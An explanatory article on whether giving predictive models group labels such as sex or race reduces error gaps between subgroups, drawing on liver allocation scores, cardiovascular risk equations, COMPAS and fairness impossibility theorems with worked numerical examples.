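# Giving models group labels to reduce error gaps between subgroups: when it helps and when it fails

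## What are group labels, and where can they enter a model?

A group label is a recorded value that places a person in a group, such as their sex, race or age band. Models that predict things about people, such as who will have a heart attack or who will repay a loan, often make more mistakes for one group than for another. Some developers withhold the label because they believe a model that never receives a person's race or sex cannot discriminate by it. Others supply it because they expect a model without it to misjudge some groups. The question is whether supplying labels narrows the differences in error between groups, and when it leaves them unchanged or widens them.

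In July 2023, the US liver transplant system added sex as an input to the score it uses to rank patients on the waiting list. The score, called MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease), has been used since 2002 and estimates from laboratory tests how likely a patient is to survive the next three months. Sicker patients get higher scores and come first. One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work. People with little muscle have less creatinine in their blood, so their kidneys look healthier than they are. *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide from the US transplant network (OPTN), explains that women tend to have less muscle than men, so the old score understated their risk of dying on the list. The new version, MELD 3.0, adds 1.33 points for adult women.

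The argument continued. The physicians O'Leary and Bajaj would replace sex with a direct measurement of muscle mass, which sex stands in for. The evidence on results is also mixed. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) found that women's survival disadvantage on the list persisted after the change. UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, describes an analysis in which the gap between the sexes narrowed.

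People also choose the rules for recording a label. The transplant network (OPTN) keeps one field for birth sex and another for "Sex for Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", which the hospital fills in after consulting the patient. OPTN advises hospitals to consider entering "female" in the second field for a patient recorded as male at birth who takes feminizing hormones. Adolescents of both sexes get the 1.33 points, because the network found no gap between boys and girls in its data.

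A context label records the setting a case comes from, such as the hospital, the dialect of a text or the background of a photograph, rather than a trait of the person. Which label is worth recording depends on the purpose. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the example of Gender Shades, a study of facial analysis software. The study sorted faces by skin type because racial categories shift with time and place. They add that dialect may matter most to the performance of software that detects toxic language, though a legal audit could still need the legally protected categories.

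### Scores, cut-offs and errors

Most of the models discussed here produce a score, often the probability that a person has or will have some outcome. The score becomes a decision when the model flags everyone above a cut-off. For example, US cholesterol guidance sorts adults by their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease into low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) and high (10% or more), according to *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on the new rules. These cut-offs are shared, meaning that the same ones apply to everyone.

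A model with a cut-off can err by missing people who have the outcome or by flagging people who do not. The invented counts below are for a model that screens two groups for a disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick, flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Sick, missed | 60 | 60 |
| Healthy, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 660 | 860 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. The model makes 100 mistakes on the 1,000 cases in each group, so its accuracy is 90% in both. An error gap is the difference between groups in a stated error measure. Here the error gap in accuracy is zero.

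Sensitivity, the share of sick people whom the model flags, is 80% in group A (240 of 300) and 40% in group B (40 of 100), a gap of 40 percentage points. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the model does not flag, is 94% in group A and 96% in group B. The model misses a sick member of group B three times as often as a sick member of group A, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem. Saying that a model has "no error gap" therefore means little without naming the measure.

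Researchers who want a single number often use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. It depends heavily on how they define the groups. With groups A and B, it is 90%. If they split each group into sick and healthy members, as is common in image classification, it falls to 40%, the accuracy for sick members of B.

Several formal definitions of fairness amount to a demand that one particular gap be zero. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, set out two of the most common. Write A for the group, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the model's decision. Equality of opportunity requires

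P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

which is equal sensitivity. Demographic parity drops the condition on Y and requires only that the model flag the same share of each group. The model in the table fails both tests, since it flags 28% of group A and 8% of group B.

Calibration within groups is a property of a model's scores before anyone applies a cut-off. A model is calibrated within groups if, among members of a group given a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and the same holds for every other score and group. A perfectly calibrated model can still have unequal error rates, and one could have produced the table. Suppose it gave 280 people in group A a risk of 86% and the other 720 a risk of 8%, and in group B gave 80 people a risk of 50% and the other 920 a risk of 7%. Each risk matches, to the nearest percentage point, the share of people given it who are sick.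 A shared cut-off of 40% then yields the counts above, with sensitivity twice as high in group A as in group B. When base rates differ this much, closing the gap on one measure often creates a gap on another.

### Four places for a label

The most direct way to use a group label is to give it to the model as an input at prediction, which makes the model group-aware. The label may only add a constant, as in MELD 3.0, or it may change the whole formula. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which US doctors long used to estimate heart risk, had separate versions by sex and race. Their successor, PREVENT, keeps the split by sex but drops race, as *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* describes. PREVENT is therefore group-aware for sex and group-blind for race, so each term has to be used with a specific label.

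Developers can instead use the label only in training. If they want the model in the table to miss fewer sick members of group B, they can reweight the training data so that each mistake on such a person counts several times. Or they can constrain the training, for example with a penalty that grows as the difference between the two groups' sensitivities increases. With either method, nobody has to state their group to get a prediction. The model is still group-blind, which means that it does not receive the group label when it predicts, whether or not its developers used the label to train it.

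A label can also enter after training, when someone sets a separate cut-off for each group. The hospital could leave the scores alone and flag members of group B at a lower score. That would catch some of the 60 sick people the model now misses, but it would probably also flag more healthy members of group B. If using the label as an input only adds a constant to one group's scores, it selects the same people as a lower cut-off for that group would. The two methods differ when the label changes how much the other inputs count, as it did in the Pooled Cohort Equations.

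Finally, developers can withhold the label from the model and use it only in testing, to measure the error gaps. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) did this with the records of 361,778 patients in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. PREVENT does not use race as an input, but the researchers had it on file and could check the predictions separately in Asian and Hispanic subgroups. Without such a check, the size of the gap is unknown, as with the blood-pressure model in *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026). Its source data recorded sex, but the developers did not use it as an input, to divide the data or to break down the results. They warn readers not to take the overall figures as evidence of equal performance for men and women.

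A group-blind policy, usually called fairness through unawareness, keeps group labels out of a model in the belief that this makes it fair. It clearly rules out using the label as an input. It also rules out separate cut-offs for each group, at least under the definition in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), which bars the label from both the construction of the score and the choice of threshold. The definitions differ on training. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), count any model whose inputs exclude the label as satisfying the policy, so developers can still use the label in training. The 2022 paper's ban on using it in "the construction of the score" seems to cover training too, as does the wording of Wang and colleagues, who speak of leaving demographic information out of the decision-making or modelling process. None of these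 definitions forbids testing by group, but an organisation that responds to the policy by not collecting labels at all gives up such testing along with every other use of them.

The law makes similar distinctions. American lawyers call it disparate treatment when a decision is explicitly based on a protected attribute, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that people often think unawareness avoids it. US health regulation is less strict and does not generally ban inputs that measure such attributes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, hospitals and other covered bodies must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and must deal with the risk of discrimination.

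### How the dispute began

Unawareness is appealing because it is easy to understand and an auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs. The best-known reply is *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which calls the policy "fairness through blindness". It objects that other data can reveal the group even after someone deletes the label, and that ignoring the group can itself cause mistakes.

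Their own principle is that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. To make this exact they assume a distance d(x, y) for every pair of people, running from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who are entirely unlike. The classifier M may involve chance, so that it gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair,

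D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. With the simplest choice of D and a yes-or-no decision, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of a yes.

The "awareness" in the title is awareness of this distance, and the definition does not require giving a model group labels. The label matters because the right distance may depend on it. Dwork and colleagues imagine two groups with different customs. In the first, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the second, the reverse is true. An employer who wants the most talented people but knows only the second group's customs recruits finance students from both. The employer may hire the same proportion of each group and still pick the wrong people from the first. A gifted engineer from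 the first group and a gifted financier from the second are far apart when measured by field of study alone, though they are alike for this employer's purposes. Creatinine presents the opposite problem. The old liver score treats a man and a woman with identical readings as alike, but the woman's kidneys are probably worse.

The example is invented, and it proves only that blindness can cause errors, not how often or how large. The framework also needs somebody to supply a distance. The paper treats this as one of its hardest problems and suggests that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose one. It also suggests that comparisons within a group could come partly from machine learning, but that comparisons across groups, which were the original source of disagreement, may need human insight and knowledge of the field.

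Fifteen years later, both policies have active supporters. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a growing trend of removing demographic variables from clinical prediction models. Danesi and colleagues argue for keeping them, saying that dropping sensitive variables can make outcomes less equal between subgroups.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from information that a model's other inputs leave out. In the liver score, sex improves the estimate of a patient's risk because the score doesn't measure muscle. If hospitals measured muscle directly, as O'Leary and Bajaj propose, they might rank the man and the woman correctly without using sex. The argument from similarity therefore supports giving a model the label only where the label adds information that the other inputs lack.

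## When does group membership add information?

A group label can improve the best possible prediction only if people whose other inputs are identical still differ in risk by group. Write Y for the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it does not), A for the group and X for everything else the model receives. The label adds nothing when

P(Y = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X).

Group membership adds no information if learning a patient's group, A, does not change the estimated risk once a doctor knows the other inputs, X. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Whether it holds depends on X as much as on A. For example, sex adds information to the liver score because the other inputs leave out muscle mass.

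The best prediction open to a group-blind model is E[Y | X], the share of people with inputs X who have the outcome. The best group-aware prediction is E[Y | X, A], the same share among members of the person's own group. "Best" here assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. A simple formula connects the two:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] · P(A = a | X).

The blind prediction is therefore an average of the groups' risks, weighted by each group's share of the people with those inputs. Suppose that at some blood-pressure reading the risk is 30% in group A and 10% in group B, and three quarters of the people with that reading belong to group A. The blind model gives all of them a risk of 25%. This is 5 percentage points too low for group A and 15 points too high for group B, so the smaller group gets the larger error.

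With two groups, knowing the label lowers the average squared error (the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome) among people with the same inputs by

p(1 − p)d²,

where p is group A's share of those people and d is the difference between the two groups' risks. In the blood-pressure example the gain is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.0075. It vanishes when d is zero, which is conditional independence again. It also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, which happens when the other inputs nearly reveal the group. The economists Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite research in which data on what people buy identified their gender almost perfectly. A blind model with such data can predict about as well as an aware one. But p is also close to 0 or 1 when one group is simply rare, and then a small average gain can hide a large gain for each of its members.

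### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use the direction of causation to determine when the condition holds. The inputs can cause the outcome, as when smoking causes lung disease, or the outcome can cause the inputs, as when an infection causes a fever. Each direction has two simple cases.

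| | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Does the group label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input value is | Risk at given inputs | No |
| Outcome shift | Risk at given inputs | How common each input value is | Yes |
| Label shift | Base rate | How the disease shows itself | Yes |
| Presentation shift | How the disease shows itself | Base rate | Yes |

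"Covariate" is another word for an input. The "label" in label shift is the recorded outcome, not the group label.

Covariate shift occurs, for example, when age and smoking determine the risk of a lung disease in the same way for everyone, but one group has more smokers and therefore more disease. A model that uses each patient's age and smoking history already accounts for this difference, so the group label adds no information.

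Under outcome shift, the groups have different risks even when their inputs are the same. Diabetes in the United States is close to this pattern because Asian Americans are more likely to have it than White Americans of the same age and body mass index (BMI). Pfohl and colleagues assume that such differences come from an unrecorded cause that is more common in one group, not from group membership itself. On that assumption, the label helps because it partly stands in for the unrecorded cause.

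A diagnostic test illustrates label shift. Suppose the test is positive for 80% of infected people and negative for 90% of uninfected people in both groups, but 20% of one group and only 2% of the other are infected. A positive result then means a 67% chance of infection in the high-prevalence group and a 14% chance in the low-prevalence group. If the groups are equal in size, a model without group labels gives everyone with a positive result a risk of about 50%. Adding the label corrects the estimate for both groups, but it can create a gap in sensitivity between them that the model did not have before.

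Creatinine illustrates presentation shift. Even if kidney disease were equally common in men and women, women with the disease would tend to have lower creatinine readings than men with it, so a model would need the patient's sex as an input to interpret a reading.

Real populations usually mix these patterns, and the label generally helps then too. Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. Adding the label improved the predicted probabilities in every setting except covariate shift and one where the input nearly revealed the group. But sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse.

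Developers rarely know which pattern produced their data, but they can test for conditional independence. They train a model without the group label and measure its performance in one group. Then they reweight the whole population so that its mix of inputs matches that group's, and measure performance again. If the label adds nothing, the two results should agree, apart from chance. Pfohl and colleagues applied this test to Californian census records, with race and ethnicity as the label. The label improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but it brought only minor improvements when the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. A label's value in one task is therefore a poor guide to its value in another, even in the same survey.

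### Why the best aware model is calibrated within groups

The best group-aware model may give a risk of 30% to group B members with different inputs. For each combination of inputs that gets this score, 30% of the group B members with that combination have the outcome, so 30% of all group B members with this score have it. The same is true for every score and every group, so the model is calibrated within groups.

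For the best blind model, the argument works only for the population as a whole. Among people with a score of 30%, the true rate may be 35% in group A and 20% in group B. If group A makes up two thirds of these people, the score is right on average, but it is too low for group A and too high for group B.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, studied survey records of about 18,000 American adults. They first predicted diabetes risk from age and BMI, without race or ethnicity. Among all people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but the rate among Asian patients with that score was about 2%. White patients with a predicted risk of 2% had a rate just under 1.5%. Adding race and ethnicity to the model largely corrected these errors, while adding other inputs instead, including family history, waist measurement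 and income, did not. In these data, the label seems to carry information that the usual clinical and social measurements do not capture.

A more accurate risk estimate changes a decision only if it moves the patient across the cut-off. With a screening cut-off of 1.5%, the blind and aware models gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Most patients whose recommendation changed were close to the cut-off, where the benefits of screening roughly equal its costs. If one screening costs $100, Coots and colleagues estimate that using the aware model instead of the blind one is worth about $1.50 per person. They expect larger gains where screening places are scarce. If only the half of Americans at highest risk could be screened, the cut-off would be about 6%, and the benefit to minority patients would be roughly ten times as large.

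### A gap the label can narrow, and one it cannot

Suppose every patient gets the same test result, so the test is uninformative. Groups A and B are equal in size, and 80% of patients in group A are sick, compared with 40% in group B. A model without group labels gives everyone a 60% risk and, with a cut-off of 50%, flags them all. It is wrong about 20% of group A and 60% of group B. A model with group labels flags only group A. The error rate stays at 20% in group A but falls to 40% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 and neither group is worse off by this measure.

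Results differ on other measures. The aware model lowers the average squared error of the predicted risks from 0.20 to 0.16 in group A and from 0.28 to 0.24 in group B, so the gap stays at 0.08. But it misses every sick member of group B, all of whom the blind model caught.

Now suppose the test is useful and means the same thing in both groups: 90% of patients with a positive result are sick, and 40% of those with a negative result. In group A 80% of patients test positive, and in group B only 20% do. The best model flags the positives, whether or not it knows the group. It is wrong about 10% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, which gives these error rates:

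Group A: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

Group B: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34

This is covariate shift, and the label cannot reduce either number. Group B does worse because more of its members get the less informative test result. To help them, the hospital needs a better test or another input that separates sick from healthy patients among those who test negative.

The hospital could still equalise the error rates by levelling down, that is, by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Without a group label, it would have to leave some positives unflagged at random, and the rates would meet only at 40%. With the label, it could worsen predictions for group A alone, and the rates would meet at 34%. A label that is useless for prediction can therefore still limit the damage from levelling down, although nobody in group B gets a better prediction.

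### What economists have proved

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a general case for supplying the label in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses a prediction, for example through separate cut-offs, but not how it produces one. In their college admissions example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. If the same grades mean different things in different groups, a college needs the label to find the strongest applicants from each group, as does the employer imagined by Dwork and colleagues.

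*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this with a planner who has a limited number of places to fill and may value good outcomes more highly in one group than in another. Whatever weights the planner gives the groups, the best policy is to predict each person's outcome from all available characteristics, including group, and then admit everyone whose prediction is above a cut-off set for their group. A stronger preference for the disadvantaged group lowers that group's cut-off but does not change the predictions.

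The result holds even if the recorded outcome is biased. For example, an employer might have only performance reviews and suspect that managers mark one group down. The planner (here, the employer) still uses the reviews and corrects for the bias afterwards. But this correction depends on the planner's beliefs about the size of the bias, and the theorem does not guarantee that those beliefs are accurate. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, add that many decisions have no precisely defined outcome to predict, and that the choice of a stand-in can have large effects.

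Two more assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real policy. The planner must be free to set a different cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid. The planner must also make the decisions. If private firms make them and some firms want to discriminate, Rambachan and colleagues find that restricting the inputs can be sensible, because a firm can use extra characteristics to screen people out. In their model, restrictions are no longer justified if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

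Liang and colleagues also study a regulator who controls only the inputs, while a developer who cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. The regulator may care about accuracy, the gap between the groups' errors, or any mix of the two. The only requirement is that the regulator welcomes any change that lowers group A's error, group B's error or the gap without raising either of the other two.

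Whether such a regulator should exclude the label depends on the other inputs. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it. They call inputs group-skewed if one group has a strictly lower error than the other under its own best algorithm, and an equal or lower error under the other group's best algorithm. The useless test is group-balanced. Flagging everyone is best for group A and gives it the lower error rate (20% against 60% for group B), while flagging nobody is best for group B and gives it the lower rate (40% against 80% for group A). The useful test is group-skewed, because the same algorithm is best for both groups and group A has the lower error under it.

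They prove that if the inputs are strictly group-balanced, excluding the label is worse for every regulator of this kind, whatever their priorities. With the useless test and no label, the only way to equalise error rates is to flag people by the toss of a coin, which gives both groups an error rate of 50%. With the label, a regulator who insists on equality can have 40% in both groups, and one who cares about accuracy can have 20% and 40%. If the inputs are group-skewed, some regulators lose nothing by excluding the label. One who cares only about accuracy gets the same result from the useful test either way. (This second half of the theorem needs a further condition: the outcome that is best for each group must be no worse for the developer than having no inputs at all.)

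The label can also make other inputs more acceptable to a regulator. Liang and colleagues imagine a disease that half of each group has and a test that is always right for the first group but right only 60% of the time for the second. Without the test, both groups have an error rate of 50%. With it, the rates are 0% and 40%. Without the label, a regulator who cares only about equality would ban the test. With the label, the regulator could add noise to the first group's results until both rates were 40%, which is better for both groups than a ban.

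That example assumes that Liang and colleagues' regulator can blur an input or add noise to it, differently for each group, as well as allow or ban it. The theorem compares a ban on the label with the best of these treatments, not with giving the developer the label. If the regulator puts enough weight on the gap, the best treatment may involve levelling down. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm is trained on the same population in which it will be used. It is therefore a weaker argument for ordinary group-aware models than it first appears.

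The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), concludes that making predictions less accurate for both groups to increase fairness is justified only when inputs are group-skewed. A choice is "justified" here if someone who cared enough about equality would make it.

Both patterns can matter in practice. Liang and colleagues used records of 48,784 patients to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The algorithm that was best for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. The one that was best for White patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. Black patients did worse under both, so the inputs were group-skewed. In a second dataset, on whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, each group's best algorithm had an error rate of about 39% for both men and women. Allowing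 a separate algorithm for each group brought little improvement in either dataset for someone who cared only about overall accuracy or only about equality, but it helped those who wanted some of each.

### When the sample is small

These results all assume full knowledge of the population, but a developer has only a sample. If the sample is small, a label that is informative in principle can make predictions worse. Suppose that among people with the same inputs, the true risk is 8% in group A and 10% in group B, and the data contain 2,000 such people from group A and 20 from group B. An estimate from group B alone will typically miss that group's true risk by nearly 7 percentage points, because one extra case among 20 people moves the estimate by 5 points. An estimate from both groups together will be close to 8%, which is only about 2 points off for group B. With these risks, group B needs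 roughly 260 people in the sample before its own data give the better estimate.

Rambachan and colleagues similarly show that the planner can rely on an ordinary trained predictor only in the limit, as the training data grow. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides a method for estimating Liang and colleagues' trade-off from a sample and testing whether an algorithm is already on the frontier, where no alternative could improve both accuracy and fairness.

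A group label can also fail to help when the group is small relative to the others. In the census income task, Pfohl and colleagues found that their blind model was miscalibrated for people in the "Other" category of race and ethnicity. Giving the model the label did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. They suggest that the category's small share of the data may have been the reason. A single model learns mostly from the larger groups and may make little use of a label that matters for few cases.

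How much data a label needs also depends on how the model uses it. Developers have to estimate only one extra number to add a constant for women, as in MELD 3.0. But if each group gets its own formula, as in the Pooled Cohort Equations, they have to estimate every coefficient from that group's data alone.

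## Why can a group-aware model have larger error gaps?

A group label can increase both a model's accuracy and its error gaps, even with unlimited data. The clearest case is label shift, where the groups differ only in how common the disease is.

Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of group A and a tenth of group B are sick. The test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% in both groups, so it is positive for 400 sick and 100 healthy people in group A, and for 80 sick and 180 healthy people in group B. A group-blind model assigns a risk of 63% to everyone who tests positive, because 480 of these 760 people are sick. A group-aware model assigns them a risk of 80% in group A and 31% in group B. Both models flag anyone with a risk above 50%.

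| | Blind model, group A | Blind model, group B | Aware model, group A | Aware model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after a positive test | 63% | 63% | 80% | 31% |
| Risk after a negative test | 10% | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

The aware model flags nobody in group B. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, because the model avoids 180 false alarms in group B and misses 80 more sick people. But those 80 are all the sick people the blind model caught in group B, so the gap in sensitivity grows from zero to 80 points. The gap in accuracy also grows, to 10 points, but in group B's favour.

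The label corrected the risk estimate for members of group B who test positive. Their risk is 31%, and the blind model's estimate was twice that. The harm comes from combining the corrected estimate with a cut-off of 50%, which gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm. Few doctors would accept that for a serious, treatable disease. At any shared cut-off between 20% and 31%, the two models flag the same people. At 15%, a gap opens again because the aware model flags everyone in group A but only those who test positive in group B, so sensitivity is 100% in group A and 80% in group B.

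### How a shared cut-off produces the gap

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the risk divided by one minus the risk. With Y for the outcome, X for the test result and A for the group, as before,

odds of disease given X and A = odds of disease in the group × P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0).

The last factor measures the strength of the evidence, and under label shift it is the same in both groups. For a positive test it is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Group A starts with odds of 1, so a positive result gives odds of 4, or a risk of 80%. Group B starts with odds of 1/9, so the same result gives odds of 4/9, or 31%. A person's risk passes a 50% cut-off when this factor is above 1 in group A or above 9 in group B. A blind model uses the same evidence threshold for both groups.

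Under label shift, by definition, sick people have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, and so do healthy people. The same is then true of any score a model computes from those inputs alone, so sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups at every shared cut-off. Pfohl and colleagues show that this holds for any blind model, good or bad. The best aware model gains calibration within groups but loses this guarantee of equal error rates.

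In the other three patterns of difference between groups, neither model has such a guarantee. The blind model may already have a gap, and adding the label may widen or narrow it.

### Calibration against equal error rates

The example is a case of a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions on a risk score:

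- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The theorem applies to any score, whether or not it uses a group label. Similarly, a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

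The proof can be short because it needs only average scores, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a recent restatement of these results, points out. Let p be a group's base rate, and let S₁ and S₀ be the average scores of its sick and healthy members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate:

p = p·S₁ + (1 − p)·S₀.

Suppose S₁ and S₀ are the same in both groups, and the other group's base rate is q. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

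(p − q)(1 − S₁ + S₀) = 0.

Either the base rates are equal, or S₁ exceeds S₀ by 1, which means every sick person scores 100% and every healthy person scores 0%. In the hospital example, the blind model gives sick people an average risk of 52% in both groups, while the aware model gives them 68% in group A and 25% in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for decisions instead of scores. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. In any group,

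false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity,

where the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same sensitivity and specificity. (*The Pokémon Theorem* notes the exceptions: decisions that produce no true positives or no false positives.)

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were roughly true in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39%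 for White defendants, so the error rates had to differ if the predictive values were equal.

The equation also shows how much the test would have to improve to remove the conflict. In group A of the hospital example, the PPV and the sensitivity are both 80%. Matching both figures in group B would require a better test, with a false positive rate of about 2% in that group (a specificity of 98% instead of 80%).

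Withholding the label does not necessarily avoid the conflict either. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove that as a model's average error approaches that of the best group-aware model, its scores must come closer to calibration within groups. When base rates differ, the smallest possible gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome also grows. A blind model that predicts almost as well as the best aware model therefore has almost the same gap. In their experiments on census data and Broward County records, ordinary training produced scores fairly close to calibrated for various groups, even when the model did not receive the group label.

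*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that these theorems apply to a single output, whereas a hospital has two, the risk score and the decision based on it. A calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates, as the aware model's score does in the hospital example when the shared cut-off is 25%. The predictive value must then differ between the groups. In the example, 80% of flagged people in group A are sick, but only 31% of those in group B.

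### Predicting hospital admissions with and without race

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, observed a similar pattern in real records. They trained two neural networks on 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019 to predict whether the patient would be admitted. Both networks received the patient's main complaint, vital signs, age, sex, urgency rating, and time and mode of arrival, but only one received race. To make sure that race caused any difference between the networks, they started both from the same weights, trained them on the same visits in the same order, and repeated the training 50 times.

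Adding race barely changed the usual overall measures. Accuracy was 76.8% with or without it. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a random admitted patient above a random non-admitted patient, rose from 0.8381 to 0.8388. Adding race did change the results for individual groups. In the table, the arrows run from the model without race to the model with it.

| | Admission rate | Change in average predicted risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
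|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points | 64.7% → 65.4% | 82.9% → 82.1% | 75.0% → 74.8% |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 points | 53.5% → 43.2% | 88.6% → 92.9% | 78.6% → 78.8% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 points | 48.9% → 38.9% | 89.9% → 94.3% | 79.6% → 80.4% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 58.0% → 54.5% | 89.9% → 91.1% | 80.0% → 79.7% |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 points | 58.4% → 55.2% | 90.4% → 91.6% | 80.7% → 80.6% |

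The gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients doubled from 11 to 22 points, and the gap between White and Hispanic patients grew from 16 to 26. As in the hospital example, accuracy rose slightly in the two groups whose sensitivity fell most. On these figures, adding race led the model to miss about 735 more admissions and raise about 774 fewer false alarms among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the validation data.

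Licoppe and colleagues also repeated the comparison after copying records at random until every group was as large as the White group. The average predicted risk then rose by 3.2 points for White patients and fell by 1.5 for Black and 3.0 for Hispanic patients. (The paper's abstract quotes these figures, not those in the table.) When they shuffled the race labels among patients at prediction time, the shifts almost disappeared. Since the shifts persisted when the groups were equal in size, the small numbers of Black and Hispanic patients cannot fully explain them. Different admission rates probably explain much of the shifts, because copying records at random leaves those rates roughly unchanged.

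The records do not fit pure label shift, because the model without race already had an 11-point gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients. The size of the drop depends on the cut-off, which the paper does not state. The data come from one hospital, and some patients had visits in both the training and the validation data.

The outcome was whether patients were admitted, which can differ from whether they needed admission. If doctors sent home some Black patients who should have stayed, the model with race may have learned to repeat the mistake, and its sensitivity does not measure how well it identifies those patients. Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model could lead to missed or delayed admissions. They advise against including race in models based on disease processes unless developers first test its effect. Their results support testing, but cannot show which model better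 identifies patients who need admission.

### A separate cut-off for each group

If a shared cut-off creates the gap, a hospital can try giving each group its own. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes how to choose the cut-offs using a model's finished scores, without changing the model. For each group, the developer plots the sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, which produces a curve called an ROC curve.

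To equalise sensitivity alone, the developer picks a point at the same height on each group's curve. The best height depends on how harmful missed cases are compared with false alarms. Equalising the false positive rate as well is harder, because every group must then be at the same point. If the curves meet only at their ends, where the model flags nobody or everybody, the method uses two cut-offs in some groups and decides at random whether to flag people between them. The shared point can be no higher than the curve of the group that the score predicts worst at that false positive rate.

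Hardt and colleagues prove that the best decision rule under either requirement can always be derived from the best group-aware score. As in Rambachan and colleagues' theorem, fairness changes the cut-offs, not the predictions. Setting the cut-offs requires data on scores, groups and outcomes. Each person's group must also be known at prediction time to apply them.

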